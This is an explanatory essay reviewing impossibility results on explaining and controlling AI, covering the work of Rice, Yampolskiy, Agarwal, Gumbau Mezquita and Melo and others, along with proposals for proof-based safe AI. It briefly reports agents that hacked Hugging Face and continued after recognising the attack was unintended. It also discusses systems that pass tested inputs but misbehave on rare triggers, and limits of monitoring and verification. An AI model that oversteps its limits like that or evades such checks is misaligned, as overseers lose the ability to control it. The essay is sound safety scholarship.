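# Explainability and controllability of AI after the impossibility results

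## What the impossibility results prove and what they leave open

An explanation of a decision or behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an account simpler than the full computation that produced that decision or behaviour. The explanation is faithful if it matches what the system computes. Control is the ability of a person, institution or other system to bring another system into desired states. Over the past decade, several researchers have argued that no method will explain every decision by advanced AI systems or keep all such systems within bounds. Some of their arguments are informal. Others are impossibility theorems, which prove that no method can meet a stated set of demands under stated assumptions. Each theorem applies only to those demands and assumptions, so a method may still meet a slightly weaker demand.

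People want complete explanations of AI decisions because somebody has to accept or refuse those decisions and usually cannot follow the computation behind them. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes three roles: a decision maker, an explainer that simplifies the decision maker's computation, and a verifier, the person or program that checks whether to accept the result. The paper also points out that the only perfectly correct explanation is the whole computation, step by step, but the verifier needs an explanation because it cannot check that computation. Every usable explanation therefore leaves something out, and this conclusion does not depend on any impossibility theorem.

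In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) frames the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in charge while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. He holds that control must be complete because there is no such thing as partial safety when human extinction is possible. This amounts to asking for a worst-case guarantee, one that holds for every input.

### Rice's theorem and the perfect harm detector

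A guarantee about every input is of little use unless someone can check it. Computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, limits what anyone can check.

The halting problem is the problem of determining whether a given program will finish on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this correctly and in finite time for every program and input. Running the program and waiting does not solve the problem, since a program still running after a billion steps may stop at the next one. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable when no single procedure can correctly answer every instance of it.

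Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, generalised this to almost anything one might want to know about what a program does. A property is semantic if it depends only on the program's behaviour, not on how the code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, including whether a program squares its input and whether it ever prints a given word.

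Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the same reasoning to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They proved by reduction that a solution to the new problem would also solve the halting problem, which has no solution.

1. Suppose a perfect detector exists. Call it Harm(R, D). It always finishes, and it returns TRUE exactly when running program R on input D would harm humans.
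2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two lines. The first line runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world. The second calls HarmHumans(), a routine that certainly does harm and takes a finite time.
3. The second line runs only if the first one finishes. So HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I.
4. Give HaltHarm to the detector. Its answer reveals whether T halts on I, and this works for every T and every I. Turing proved that nothing can do that, so the detector cannot exist.

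In this argument, the detector inspects HaltHarm, but nobody runs it. If the second line contained some other behaviour instead of harm, the same steps would rule out a perfect detector for that behaviour. The proof of Rice's theorem works in essentially the same way.

The contradiction at step 4 arises only if the detector is correct for every pair of program and input. It does not arise if the detector sometimes returns "don't know", if it accepts only programs from a class too simple to contain HaltHarm, or if it checks only for harm within the first million steps, which it can do by simulating those steps.

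The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) a month after the paper, which the press was presenting as a refutation of safe AI design. The response mainly argues that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but not proofs about a particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is predictable, and engineers have formally verified software as large as an operating system.

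An example from Alfonseca and colleagues now illustrates CSER's point. A busy beaver is, among very simple abstract computers with a fixed number of internal states, the one that does the most before halting. No general procedure identifies busy beavers. In 2021 the answer was known only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unsolved. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They enumerated 181,385,789 machines, decided whether each one halts, and confirmed the result with Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The longest-running machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. The general problem remains undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues had said that any given size might be solved, but with methods that grow more complex without limit as the number of states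 rises.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" also addresses the objection that particular programs can be verified even if programs in general cannot. It assumes that a superintelligent machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, a computer able to run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, may contain any program. A question about one machine then becomes a question about all programs. The paper concludes that formal verification of restricted classes of programs cannot help, since problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change call for machines without such restrictions. CSER disputes the assumption, arguing that engineers could build a system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also run any program in principle, yet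 people still have reasons for what they choose to compute.

CSER has the stronger logical argument in this exchange. The theorem applies only if a system can run any program and the program can also carry out the harmful act. A short proof shows that software that runs arbitrary code in a sealed space and discards the results is both universal and harmless. Whether anyone can confine a system that way and still get useful work out of it is a question for engineering, not computability theory. CSER also concedes that a complex program may be unpredictable in practice even when predicting it is possible in principle.

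### The wider family of results

Rice's theorem is one of more than forty results that Brcic and Yampolskiy collect in their survey. They see a common pattern, which they call capacity disparity, in which a finite means has to cover something larger than itself. They sort the results into five groups by mechanism.

Rice's theorem is a limit on deduction, as are the other results that rule out reaching perfect certainty by proof. Induction is learning from finite experience, which many models always fit. The "no free lunch" theorems are limits on induction. They show that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. Some algorithms again outperform others when the problems have some structure, as real ones do.

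More data does not resolve indistinguishability, because different causes produce exactly the same observations. Someone who watches a player lose at chess cannot tell from the moves alone whether he wants to win and plays badly or wants to lose and plays well. An extra assumption about the player does help. The survey cites a theorem that behaviour in general does not reveal the preferences and planning method that produced it, even with a rule that favours simple explanations.

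Trade-offs arise when several desirable properties cannot all hold together. Arrow's theorem, the standard example, shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one satisfies every condition on a short list of reasonable ones. Intractability arises when a problem has a solution, but the solution requires too many resources. For example, some functions that a deep neural network represents compactly require an exponentially larger network if it has too few layers.

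The survey is also useful because Brcic and Yampolskiy record how well established each result is. Most of the classical theorems have full proofs, but the two claims that bear most directly on explanation and control are less well established. Unexplainability is the claim that some decisions admit no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. The survey's table lists it as not proven, because the argument treats an explanation as if it were a mathematical proof. The table lists the uncontrollability of AI as proven only loosely and "under degenerate conditions", meaning orders that refer to themselves, as in the liar paradox. The assessment is candid, since one of the survey's two authors made both arguments.

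### Four kinds of control

The uncontrollability proof also concerns only one of the four kinds of control that Yampolskiy distinguishes. He illustrates them with a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. It takes the command almost literally.
- Under implicit control it applies some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
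- Under aligned control it works out what the passenger probably wants, guesses that he needs a toilet, and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control it does not wait for a command. It stops at a gym, because it has concluded that a workout would do the passenger good.

Further down the list, the human decides less and the result depends more on how well the machine understands him, until the machine is in charge in the gym example.

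The proof rules out perfect explicit control. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that it applies equally to control over any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even to an agent's control over itself. They call this counter-intuitive and take it as a sign that the notion of explicit control needs more work, which seems right. People govern themselves and one another well enough for many purposes without perfect control, so the proof is poor evidence that machines are especially dangerous.

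### The questions the survey left open

Brcic and Yampolskiy call for a formal account of explicit control that separates its structure from its assumptions. They also ask whether implicit, aligned and delegated control are possible, and what risk each carries. They say any better definition of control should at least settle whether an agent can control itself.

Brcic and Yampolskiy raise a question about how much harmful behaviour an acceptable explanation of a given complexity can make look harmless, which may be called the worst-case gap. Suppose a lender's system refuses an applicant and the explanation is "income too low". Very many decision rules fit that explanation, and some of them discriminate by postcode. If the lender had to supply a full table of decisions by income and postcode, far fewer discriminatory rules would be consistent with it. Brcic and Yampolskiy conjecture that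 the gap widens as the explanation becomes simpler relative to the process behind it, a concern tied to their theorem that explanation favours a dishonest decision maker. They ask how to shrink the gap, and what happens to it if an explanation need only match the observed decisions with some probability, which lets more explanations count as plausible. They give no formula for the gap and do not measure it, so this is still a research programme.

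The survey also covers questions about value alignment, ethics and group decisions. Its overall conclusion is that probabilistic guarantees are attainable but 100% guarantees are impossible, both because deduction has limits and because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world.

### Agarwal's trilemma

In *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026), the independent researcher Ayushi Agarwal tries to identify which partial guarantees remain. She considers a verifier that examines a system and either certifies it or does not. The verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, complete if it never rejects a safe one, and tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system, so that doubling the size multiplies the work by some fixed factor rather than squaring it. She claims that if safety means correct behaviour over an open-ended range of inputs, a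 verifier can have any two of these properties but never all three.

One of Agarwal's two arguments is about computation. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete, even a slow one. For ordinary feedforward neural networks the question is decidable, but earlier work showed that checking even simple linear conditions on their outputs is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Agarwal notes that today's large language models have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision, so strictly speaking they cannot run every program. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to them, and the hardness result is the one that matters. This obstacle is milder than it may sound, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest instances, and typical ones may be easier.

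The other argument is that a tractable verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and an unsafe system may behave exactly like a safe one on all of them. A sound verifier must then reject the safe system along with the unsafe one. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that has a single parameter θ and outputs 1 if its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so queries outside that interval cannot distinguish them. In general, n queries leave some interval at least 1/(n+1) wide without a query. If the boundary between safe and unsafe falls in the middle of that interval, a sound verifier rejects safe systems across a range of θ at least 1/(2(n+1)) wide.

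The illustration gives the argument little support. The specification, the precise statement of the behaviour a system must show or avoid, sets the threshold at 0.05, so a sensible verifier would query 0.05 first, and that one answer would distinguish 0.04 from 0.06. A verifier allowed to look inside the system would read off θ directly. The general argument also assumes a verifier that learns about the system only by trying inputs. Under that assumption, it holds for realistic networks, which can behave well on every tested input and badly on a rare trigger. It does not apply to a verifier that reads the network's weights, though the computational argument still does. The trilemma still holds, because the hardness result is enough to rule out having all three properties together. But Agarwal's further claim that the two barriers are independent, so that removing one would leave the other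 fully in place, is wrong.

Agarwal matches each pair of properties with existing tools. Solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou search systematically for an input that breaks a rule. They are sound and complete for linear rules on bounded networks. They take exponential time in the worst case but are practical for components of moderate size. Bound propagation is sound and fast. It pushes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer and computes limits that the output cannot exceed. These limits are often looser than the true ones, so it fails to certify some safe systems. Scoring a system against a proxy, such as a learned reward model or a benchmark, is fast and passes everything that meets the proxy, but it is not sound because a system can score well and still be unsafe.

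She also ran a small experiment with a simple form of bound propagation, on a network with 32 hidden units whose output was supposed to stay at or above 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region and returned no verdict on larger ones, because its bounds were too loose. For the full region it could guarantee only that the output stayed above 0.0002. Agarwal reads this as confirming the argument from evidence, but it hardly can, because bound propagation works from the weights and tries no individual inputs. The network had also reached only 95% accuracy on a test grid, so it may have broken the rule somewhere, in which case the method was correct to withhold the certificate. The experiment does show how quickly a sound method that takes little compute can stop returning verdicts, even on a tiny network.

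### Ways to weaken a guarantee

*Impossibility theorems in AI*, a short overview on Brcic's website, reproduces advice from the computer scientist Richard Lipton. When someone proves that no method of kind X solves a problem, he suggests looking at methods outside X and checking whether X included everything worth trying. In the results above, X consists of verifiers that handle every system, never wrongly accept or reject one, always finish, and answer a question about all behaviour on all inputs. Each of these requirements can be dropped, and practical proposals often drop more than one.

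- **Restrict the class of systems.** Rice's theorem needs a class of programs rich enough to contain HaltHarm for every T. Builders can stay inside a poorer class where checking is possible. The price is capability, and Alfonseca and colleagues think the price too high for the machines they have in mind.
- **Allow the verifier to reject safe systems.** This gives up completeness and keeps soundness. Programmers already live with it: a type checker refuses some programs that would have run without error, and the programmer rewrites them until they pass. The burden moves from the verifier, which no longer has to understand every system, to the builder, who has to produce one it can understand.
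- **Accept a probability of failure.** An average-case guarantee is a promise about the expected result, or the share of failures, over a stated distribution of inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves allow that the error rate in detecting harmful machines might be made arbitrarily small, though never zero. Such a promise is exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which a system was tested and those it meets in use. It also leaves open how small is small enough, and Brcic and Yampolskiy liken that question to Pascal's wager, where a tiny probability multiplies an enormous loss.
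- **Accept a measured error.** Any explanation simpler than the full computation omits something, so one can ask for an explanation together with a figure for how far it departs from the system. The worst-case gap would be one such figure if someone found a way to compute it.
- **Narrow the question.** "Will this system ever cause harm?" is undecidable in general. "Does the output stay above 0.5 for these inputs?" is decidable for a feedforward network, and sometimes cheap to answer. An explanation can likewise cover only what a user needs for one task, and control can mean only that the system stops when told to. The difficulty then moves to choosing the question: Agarwal expects that making sure the verified inputs match those met in deployment will be harder than the verification itself.

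## The view that partial explanation and partial control are not enough

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, grants that some types of control may be possible in some situations, but expects partial control not to be enough in most cases. He holds a similar view of explanation.

### Decisions that cannot be shortened

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues for unexplainability and adds the claim of incomprehensibility, which is that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions made by advanced systems.

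Yampolskiy's main example is a mortgage lender whose neural network looks at 100 facts about an applicant and answers yes or no. The lender could hand over all 100 facts and every weight in the network, but that would just be a copy of the model and would not help the applicant. Or it could name the one or two facts that weighed most. Yampolskiy considers that explanation inaccurate, because the other facts also contributed and the network might have given a different answer based on those one or two alone. Explaining the decision to another AI doesn't help much either, because the second AI can copy the network but has the same trouble explaining what it does.

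To turn the example into an impossibility result, he compares explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file without losing any information. One can write any decision, together with the data and model behind it, as a string of bits. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give every N-bit string a different shorter code. Some decisions therefore have no shorter description that keeps all the information.

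The counting is correct, and it proves more than Yampolskiy uses, since fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. If decisions were random strings, nearly all of them would be incompressible. But the same count applies to text files and photographs, which compress well because the files people make are a tiny, orderly fraction of the possible ones. A trained network also depends on order, or it would be useless on applicants it had not seen before. So the argument shows that some possible decisions are incompressible, but it doesn't show that typical ones are, and Yampolskiy does not measure how many are.

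Lossless compression is also a stricter test than an explanation has to pass, because it must preserve the whole model, while a loan applicant only wants to know why he was refused. Suppose the system adds up points for 100 facts about him and grants the loan if the total is zero or more. Two facts subtract 50 points, and the other 98 could have added at most 40. Then "these two facts were enough to refuse the loan" is short and accurate. If the other 98 could have added 60, it would be false. For a real network, a short sufficient reason may not exist or may take too long to find. Whether one exists depends on the system and the decision, not just on the number of inputs.

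Yampolskiy himself mentions that a system could avoid the problem by making only decisions that it can explain. He advises against this because such a system would sometimes miss the best decision, which may affect safety. This drawback does not make the approach impossible, and it may be small in lending and large elsewhere.

### Explanations as proofs

His other argument comes from mathematical logic. He says an ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing that checkmate follows in 12 moves. Proofs can be too long to read or too complex to follow. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem also implies that any consistent formal system with workable rules and enough arithmetic has true statements that it cannot prove. If decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions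 have no explanation.

This argument treats two questions as one. "Why did the program refuse me?" always has a provable answer, because the program ran for a finite number of steps and a record of those steps shows that they end in a refusal. The record may be too long for anyone to follow, but Gödel's theorem does not rule it out. "Was it right to refuse me?" may have no provable answer, but that is also true when a human loan officer decides. Yampolskiy concedes that his mapping need not preserve the meaning of the decisions, so it is hard to see how a conclusion about mathematical statements applies to loans. Brcic and Yampolskiy, who list unexplainability as not proven, add that the original paper does not settle how to measure accuracy and rather vaguely equates understanding with checking a proof.

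He also argues from the limits of human cognition. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. Nobody has ever tested above a relative IQ of 250, so a concept that demands more may be beyond everyone. An adult explaining to a small child where babies come from has to simplify or make something up, and he expects the gap between a superintelligence and adults to be wider.

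That may well be true of some decisions, but the numbers don't establish it. Programmers understand software that nobody could hold in short-term memory by writing it down and dividing it into parts. People can also accept a result without surveying all of it, as with the computer-checked proof of the fifth busy beaver value. His worry about deception is harder to dismiss, since a system that can tailor an explanation to a listener's limits could also tailor a convincing lie.

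Yampolskiy's claims don't cover simple systems. He says that a tic-tac-toe program is completely explainable and that other systems lie on a spectrum between that and complete unexplainability. He is less careful in his conclusion, where he says that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. His example of checkmate in 12 moves looks like a counterexample, at least for a strong chess player.

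### The order "Disobey!"

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the journal version of his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy argues that no type of control can guarantee both safety and control. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to it would also cover the easier cases. This focus is reasonable if the hardest case can be solved, but if it can't, the easier cases may still be solvable, and he leaves most of them to future work.

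His proof starts with explicit control, under which a machine follows orders almost literally. Suppose such a machine is given the order "Disobey!" To obey, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. He concludes that the machine is not under control in either case. He compares the order to the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and distinguishes it from an order that nobody can carry out, such as "draw a four-sided triangle".

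The distinction is doubtful. If control means bringing a system into desired states, someone who orders "Disobey!" is asking for exactly the states he is not asking for. No set is identical to everything outside itself, so the order describes no goal, just as "four-sided triangle" describes no shape. The person hasn't said what he wants, so he hasn't failed to get it. A machine could reply that the order makes no sense, do no harm, and keep following sensible orders.

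This fits the survey's judgment of "degenerate conditions" and its point that the proof also applies to people. Armies function even though soldiers can't carry out the order "Disobey!" either.

Yampolskiy also draws on control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. According to Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy reasons that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But the survey points out that the theorem covers only optimal regulators, and a good enough regulator need not be optimal. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room comfortable without a model of the weather.

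### Delegated control and the types in between

Under delegated control, the machine decides what is good for people. Yampolskiy examines a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yampolskiy argues that the machine would then serve this imagined humanity, whose values present people might reject, so present people would have to give way or become different people. The imagined humanity might decide that having children is wrong and let the species die out.

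He generalises from this example that an ideal adviser with the same values as people would not be very useful, and that if its values differ from theirs, people are neither safe nor in control. The first claim is wrong. A doctor shares her patient's aim of getting well and is useful because she knows more medicine, and a superintelligence could likewise know more about how to achieve what people already want.

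People who hand over every decision are, almost by definition, no longer in control. Whether they are also unsafe is a separate question, and Yampolskiy says in the 2020 version that losing control does not necessarily mean existential risk. His case against Yudkowsky's proposal rests largely on the sudden jump from H0 to H10000000, so it is weaker against forms of delegation that leave people's values unchanged.

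Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes. Yampolskiy says each trades control against safety and guarantees neither, so humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both". He offers no separate proof, and the survey leaves the status of both types open.

Yampolskiy illustrates the trade-off with a sketched graph that isn't based on measurements. As a system's capability rises, its autonomy rises and human control falls. He also equates more autonomy with less safety. If that is right, control and safety fall together, and people aren't trading one for the other. They can trade capability instead, as Yampolskiy in effect says when he describes an equilibrium at which people sacrifice some capability for some control. He allows that such a system could be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk.

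He regards deliberate misuse as the hardest problem for anyone who thinks AI is controllable. He argues that making a machine safe from malicious people takes control away from everyone else too, and that otherwise malicious people can turn it against others. This dilemma is false because a machine could obey only some people, or obey everyone within limits, as systems with passwords and permissions already do. But these safeguards fail fairly often, so he still has a practical point.

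### From safer to safe enough

Yampolskiy concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI", and that this is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. He exempts some systems, such as a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify from its source code and which he calls fully controllable, explainable and safe. He also thinks that the problem of controlling deterministic systems, which always give the same response to the same input, is much easier and solvable in theory.

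The step from "not certain" to "not enough" is a judgement about risk, and none of the theorems support it. It also fits poorly with his equilibrium of limited risk. If partial safety has no value when extinction is possible, the equilibrium is acceptable only for systems too weak to cause extinction. The view is consistent on that reading, but it then becomes an argument for keeping systems weak and no longer shows that partial control is worthless.

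Demanding certainty would also rule out every alternative, since a world without advanced AI has no guarantee of survival either. Yampolskiy is right that small risks add up when people take them repeatedly, and that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, even in principle. The lack of a proof is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that no solution exists.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

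In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to give stronger grounds for this pessimism. He treats a general system as one that can run any program and modify itself without restriction.

For a system that stays fixed, he starts from Rice's theorem. One objection is that real hardware is finite, so a verifier could in principle check every state. He answers with Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary property holds in every finite structure. This rules out a general procedure for checking all possible finite configurations of hardware. A single fixed finite system can be checked in principle, but the check may take too long. Chess, for example, has about 10^44 positions by his figure, too many for anyone to search.

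An engineer usually has to certify only one or a few configurations. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying system may change into a different one, so his case depends heavily on what he proves about self-modification.

He represents one step of self-modification by a computable rule, Φ, which takes a program and returns its successor. P is the set of safe behaviours. He asks whether a program and its successor have the same status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. The theorem has these conditions:

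- A program that never produces an output counts as unsafe, and its successor is unsafe too.
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- The successor's behaviour depends only on the original program's behaviour, and not on how someone wrote its code.

Under these conditions, whether a program has the same status as its successor is a non-trivial property of the program's behaviour, so it is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

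Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger corollary from this: even if a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell in advance whether its successor will be. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing. His own example shows that the corollary does not follow from the theorem. In it, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and Φ produces a successor that gives an output only for the input 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so anyone who knows that a program is safe also knows that its successor will not be. The only undecidable question is whether the original program is safe.

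The corollary does hold for other rules. Suppose the successor gives an output for a number only if the original program returned 0 for that number and every smaller one. A safe program then stays safe only if it returns 0 for every input, and no algorithm can determine that in general. So whether anyone can predict the next step depends on Φ, which designers may be able to choose.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes much of this. If designers restrict Φ to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, it may never turn a safe program into an unsafe one, in which case the theorem does not apply. A system could keep changing its behaviour within those limits and stay certified. He would no longer call it general, but only because he defines generality as unrestricted self-modification. He also considers a system that stops after each change until it has been checked again. This prevents unchecked versions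 from running but causes delays.

He also argues that supervision by other AIs leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor has to be as general as the system it examines and so needs a supervisor of its own. The proof assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. He explains why a supervisor must be able to run any program, but not why it must rewrite its own code. His theorem about self-modification does not apply to a supervisor whose code stays fixed, although Rice's theorem still limits what that supervisor can decide.

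Another of his theorems, like Agarwal's argument from finite testing, is about verifiers that test a system only by trying inputs. For any finite list of inputs chosen in advance, he can construct a system that behaves well on the list and badly everywhere else. A verifier that picked its inputs at random would almost certainly catch that system, though it could still miss one that misbehaves on a single rare input. He accepts that whether a particular deployed system ever fails this way is an empirical question.

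### Neither solvable nor sufficient

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026), of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable even where someone can define it, and that solving it would not be enough to make society safe. Alignment here means ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. The argument doesn't depend on superintelligence.

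He illustrates the difficulty of defining alignment by imagining that an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system would have been aligned. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, someone who judged by results would call it misaligned. People also disagree about values and change them over time, and AI systems may influence those changes.

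On solvability, he relies partly on results about how hard verification is in the worst case, including one from *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025). Yao goes further and calls alignment through machine learning a logical contradiction. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they cannot list every rule, yet making it safe takes examples that only a complete list could supply. But machine learning works by generalising from incomplete examples, so the problem is unreliability, not contradiction. Yao also argues that the acceptable error approaches zero as capability grows without limit, but it can still be above zero at any finite capability. One of the options Yao lists is to constrain capability so that verification remains feasible.

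Großmann concedes that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, and that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. But he argues that approximate alignment is not enough, because rare failures accumulate over millions of uses, may spread when systems copy themselves, and may grow worse if competition favours less aligned behaviour. "Not solvable" therefore means that no guarantee is available across open-ended deployment, though few technologies have such a guarantee.

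Großmann's main addition to the earlier case is the argument that alignment is not sufficient. He points out that AI systems that behave acceptably on their own may do harm together. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations made up of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. This study and the others he cites show that safety training doesn't necessarily carry over to groups, but he admits that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

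Großmann's conclusion is milder than his title. He regards alignment as an important form of risk control and wants to combine it with continued monitoring, clear responsibility and more resilient institutions. Resilience helps with harm from which a society can recover, which excludes extinction. Partial safety is therefore quite valuable if most of the harm from AI is recoverable, but Großmann's remedies don't address Yampolskiy's concern if extinction is a serious possibility.

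### What would count against the view

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a single counterexample refutes a universal claim. The "Disobey!" paradox can have no counterexample, because no machine can satisfy a contradictory order. Evidence has more bearing on the claim that partial explanation and partial control are inadequate in practice.

Researchers could give people short explanations of a system's decisions, change the inputs, and ask them to predict the new decisions. They could then measure how long the explanations must be for people to reach a given accuracy, and repeat the test on more capable systems. If the required length stayed roughly constant, the compression argument would matter much less in practice, but if it rose steeply, the results would support Yampolskiy.

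His graph also makes the rough prediction that human control falls as capability rises. If newer systems did harder work and exceeded their instructions less often on the same tests, that would be evidence against him. One recent incident supports his prediction. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was unintended but continued to take part. This is good evidence that control failed, but it doesn't show that better control was impossible.

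Gumbau Mezquita's dichotomy would look much weaker if a system rewrote itself many times under a restricted set of changes, passed a sound verification check at each step, and still became good at a wide range of tasks. Großmann's claim about groups would look weaker if large populations of individually tested agents did no worse on ethical criteria than single agents.

The claim about extinction is harder to test because nobody can run repeated trials. Good results with weaker systems may also be poor evidence about a much stronger one. Someone who rejects Yampolskiy's conclusion would have to show that a particular system lacks the means to cause extinction, or that the risk of building it is lower than the risk of going without it.

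## The view that systems should be restricted until they can be proved safe

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that correctly judges the safety of every program. But a developer only has to judge the program she wants to run, and she can choose how to write it. Some researchers conclude that developers should build only systems that come with a proof of safety, instead of building a system first and looking for evidence of its safety afterwards.

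### Systems assembled from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue for this view from computability theory. They assume that a judge function J(i, o) already exists, a program that takes a system's input i and output o and returns True if the output is acceptable. A system counts as aligned if J returns True for every input. Rice's theorem implies that no verifier can decide for every system whether it is aligned, and the paper adds a more direct argument.

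For any verifier V, someone could write a program M′ that runs V on M′'s own code. If V classifies M′ as aligned, M′ gives an output that J rejects, and if V classifies M′ as misaligned, M′ gives only outputs that J accepts, so V is wrong either way.

Nobody needs M′, though, and Melo and colleagues propose that developers use only systems they can prove have the desired property. They start from a finite list of base models that have the property and a finite list of operations that preserve it. Any system built from these in finitely many steps also has the property, and the record of its assembly is the proof. The set of these systems is infinite but enumerable, so a program could list its members one by one.

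Melo and colleagues use halting as their worked example. Each addition, multiplication and activation function in a neural network takes a finite time, so a layer does too, as does any finite stack of layers. Alignment is harder to preserve. Suppose one model summarises a patient's records and a second chooses a dose from the summary. The judge may find the summary acceptable and the dose right for that summary, but the dose could still kill the patient because the summary left out an allergy. The construction therefore needs operations that have been proved to preserve alignment. Melo and colleagues leave the composition of aligned language models to future work.

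They do offer one way to secure alignment, a filter. J checks each output before it leaves the system, and if J returns False, the system gives a substitute output that J accepts. The filtered system is aligned by construction, whatever the model inside it does, as long as the model halts.

This approach depends entirely on J. J must be computable, always halt, and accept at least one output for every input. It must also capture what people value, and Melo and colleagues call defining J the main practical difficulty. Although J receives only inputs and outputs, it must somehow account for consequences too, since whether "open valve 3" is acceptable depends on what is behind the valve.

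### The halting requirement

J can check a system's output only if the system finishes producing it. A language model writes one token, a short piece of text, at a time and might never produce the token that ends its answer, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent might still never stop, because it calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop. Melo and colleagues therefore require every system to reach a final state in a manageable number of steps. They have in mind limits of around 2^80 steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second two weeks, and about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one.

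A counter that shuts the system down can enforce this. Melo and colleagues also suggest a utility function, U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with running time until it exceeds every possible reward. The counter is safer because a rising penalty stops a system only if the system really pursues that utility function, and whether a system pursues the objective its designers wrote down is the paper's original question.

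Melo and colleagues also claim that once a system is guaranteed to halt, its alignment becomes decidable. This is true if inputs have a fixed length of L bits, since a verifier can then try all 2^L of them, but not if inputs can have any length. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program T for n steps, and misbehave if T has finished by then. This program halts on every input, but it misbehaves on some input exactly when T halts, so no general procedure can tell which programs of this kind are safe. The requirement therefore has to limit input length as well as running time. Even then, 100-bit inputs give more than 10^30 cases, and Melo and colleagues accept that a decidable problem may not be tractable. A system that halts may also still be misaligned, as they accept, because it can do plenty of harm before it stops.

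### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for the proof to cover what happens in the world after the system acts. The proposal has three parts, and the paper grades each by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

- **The world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. At level 0 there isn't one, and the assumptions stay buried in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification has to hold in every possible world.
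- **The safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. At level 1 people rate the system by intuition. At level 2 another opaque AI system interprets a text in ordinary language. Level 3 consists of hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties, and level 7 would encode everything that people might want in any context.
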